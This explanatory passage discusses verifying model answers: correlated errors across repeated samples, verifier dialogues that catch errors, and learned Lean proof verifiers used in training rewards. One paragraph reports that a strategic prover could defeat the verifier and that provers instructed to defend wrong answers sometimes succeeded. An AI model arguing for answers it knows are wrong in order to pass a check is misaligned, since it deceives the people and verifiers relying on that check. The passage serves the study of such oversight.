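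Repeated samples from one model can also share an error. Sedoc and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.6 each GPQA question eight times. All eight answers agreed on 142 questions, and on 12 of those they were wrong. If each answer had an independent one-in-five chance of being wrong, all eight would be wrong on about one question in 400,000. The verifier's dialogue caught 8 of these 12 errors, which comparing the repeated answers could not have revealed.

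These experiments assume a prover that honestly defends its best answer. Sedoc and colleagues warn that a strategic prover could defeat the method, and the provers that Zhang and colleagues told to defend wrong answers sometimes succeeded. Neither group trained a prover on the verdicts.

Researchers sometimes replace an exact verifier with a learned one to save computation. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) trains language models to predict whether Lean will accept a proof, and uses their predictions in rewards for training a prover. To reduce false acceptances, it requires a proof to pass a fast model that gives a single score and then a slower one that writes feedback. Another version samples the slower model's feedback five times and accepts a proof if at least four samples predict that it is valid.

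Using two models gave more accurate verdicts than using the slower model alone, but neither version restores soundness. Both models belong to the Qwen family, so they may share blind spots, and five samples from one model almost certainly do. A developer can still run Lean as an exact check on any finished proof before relying on it, so a mistake by the learned verifiers can mislead training without letting a false theorem through.
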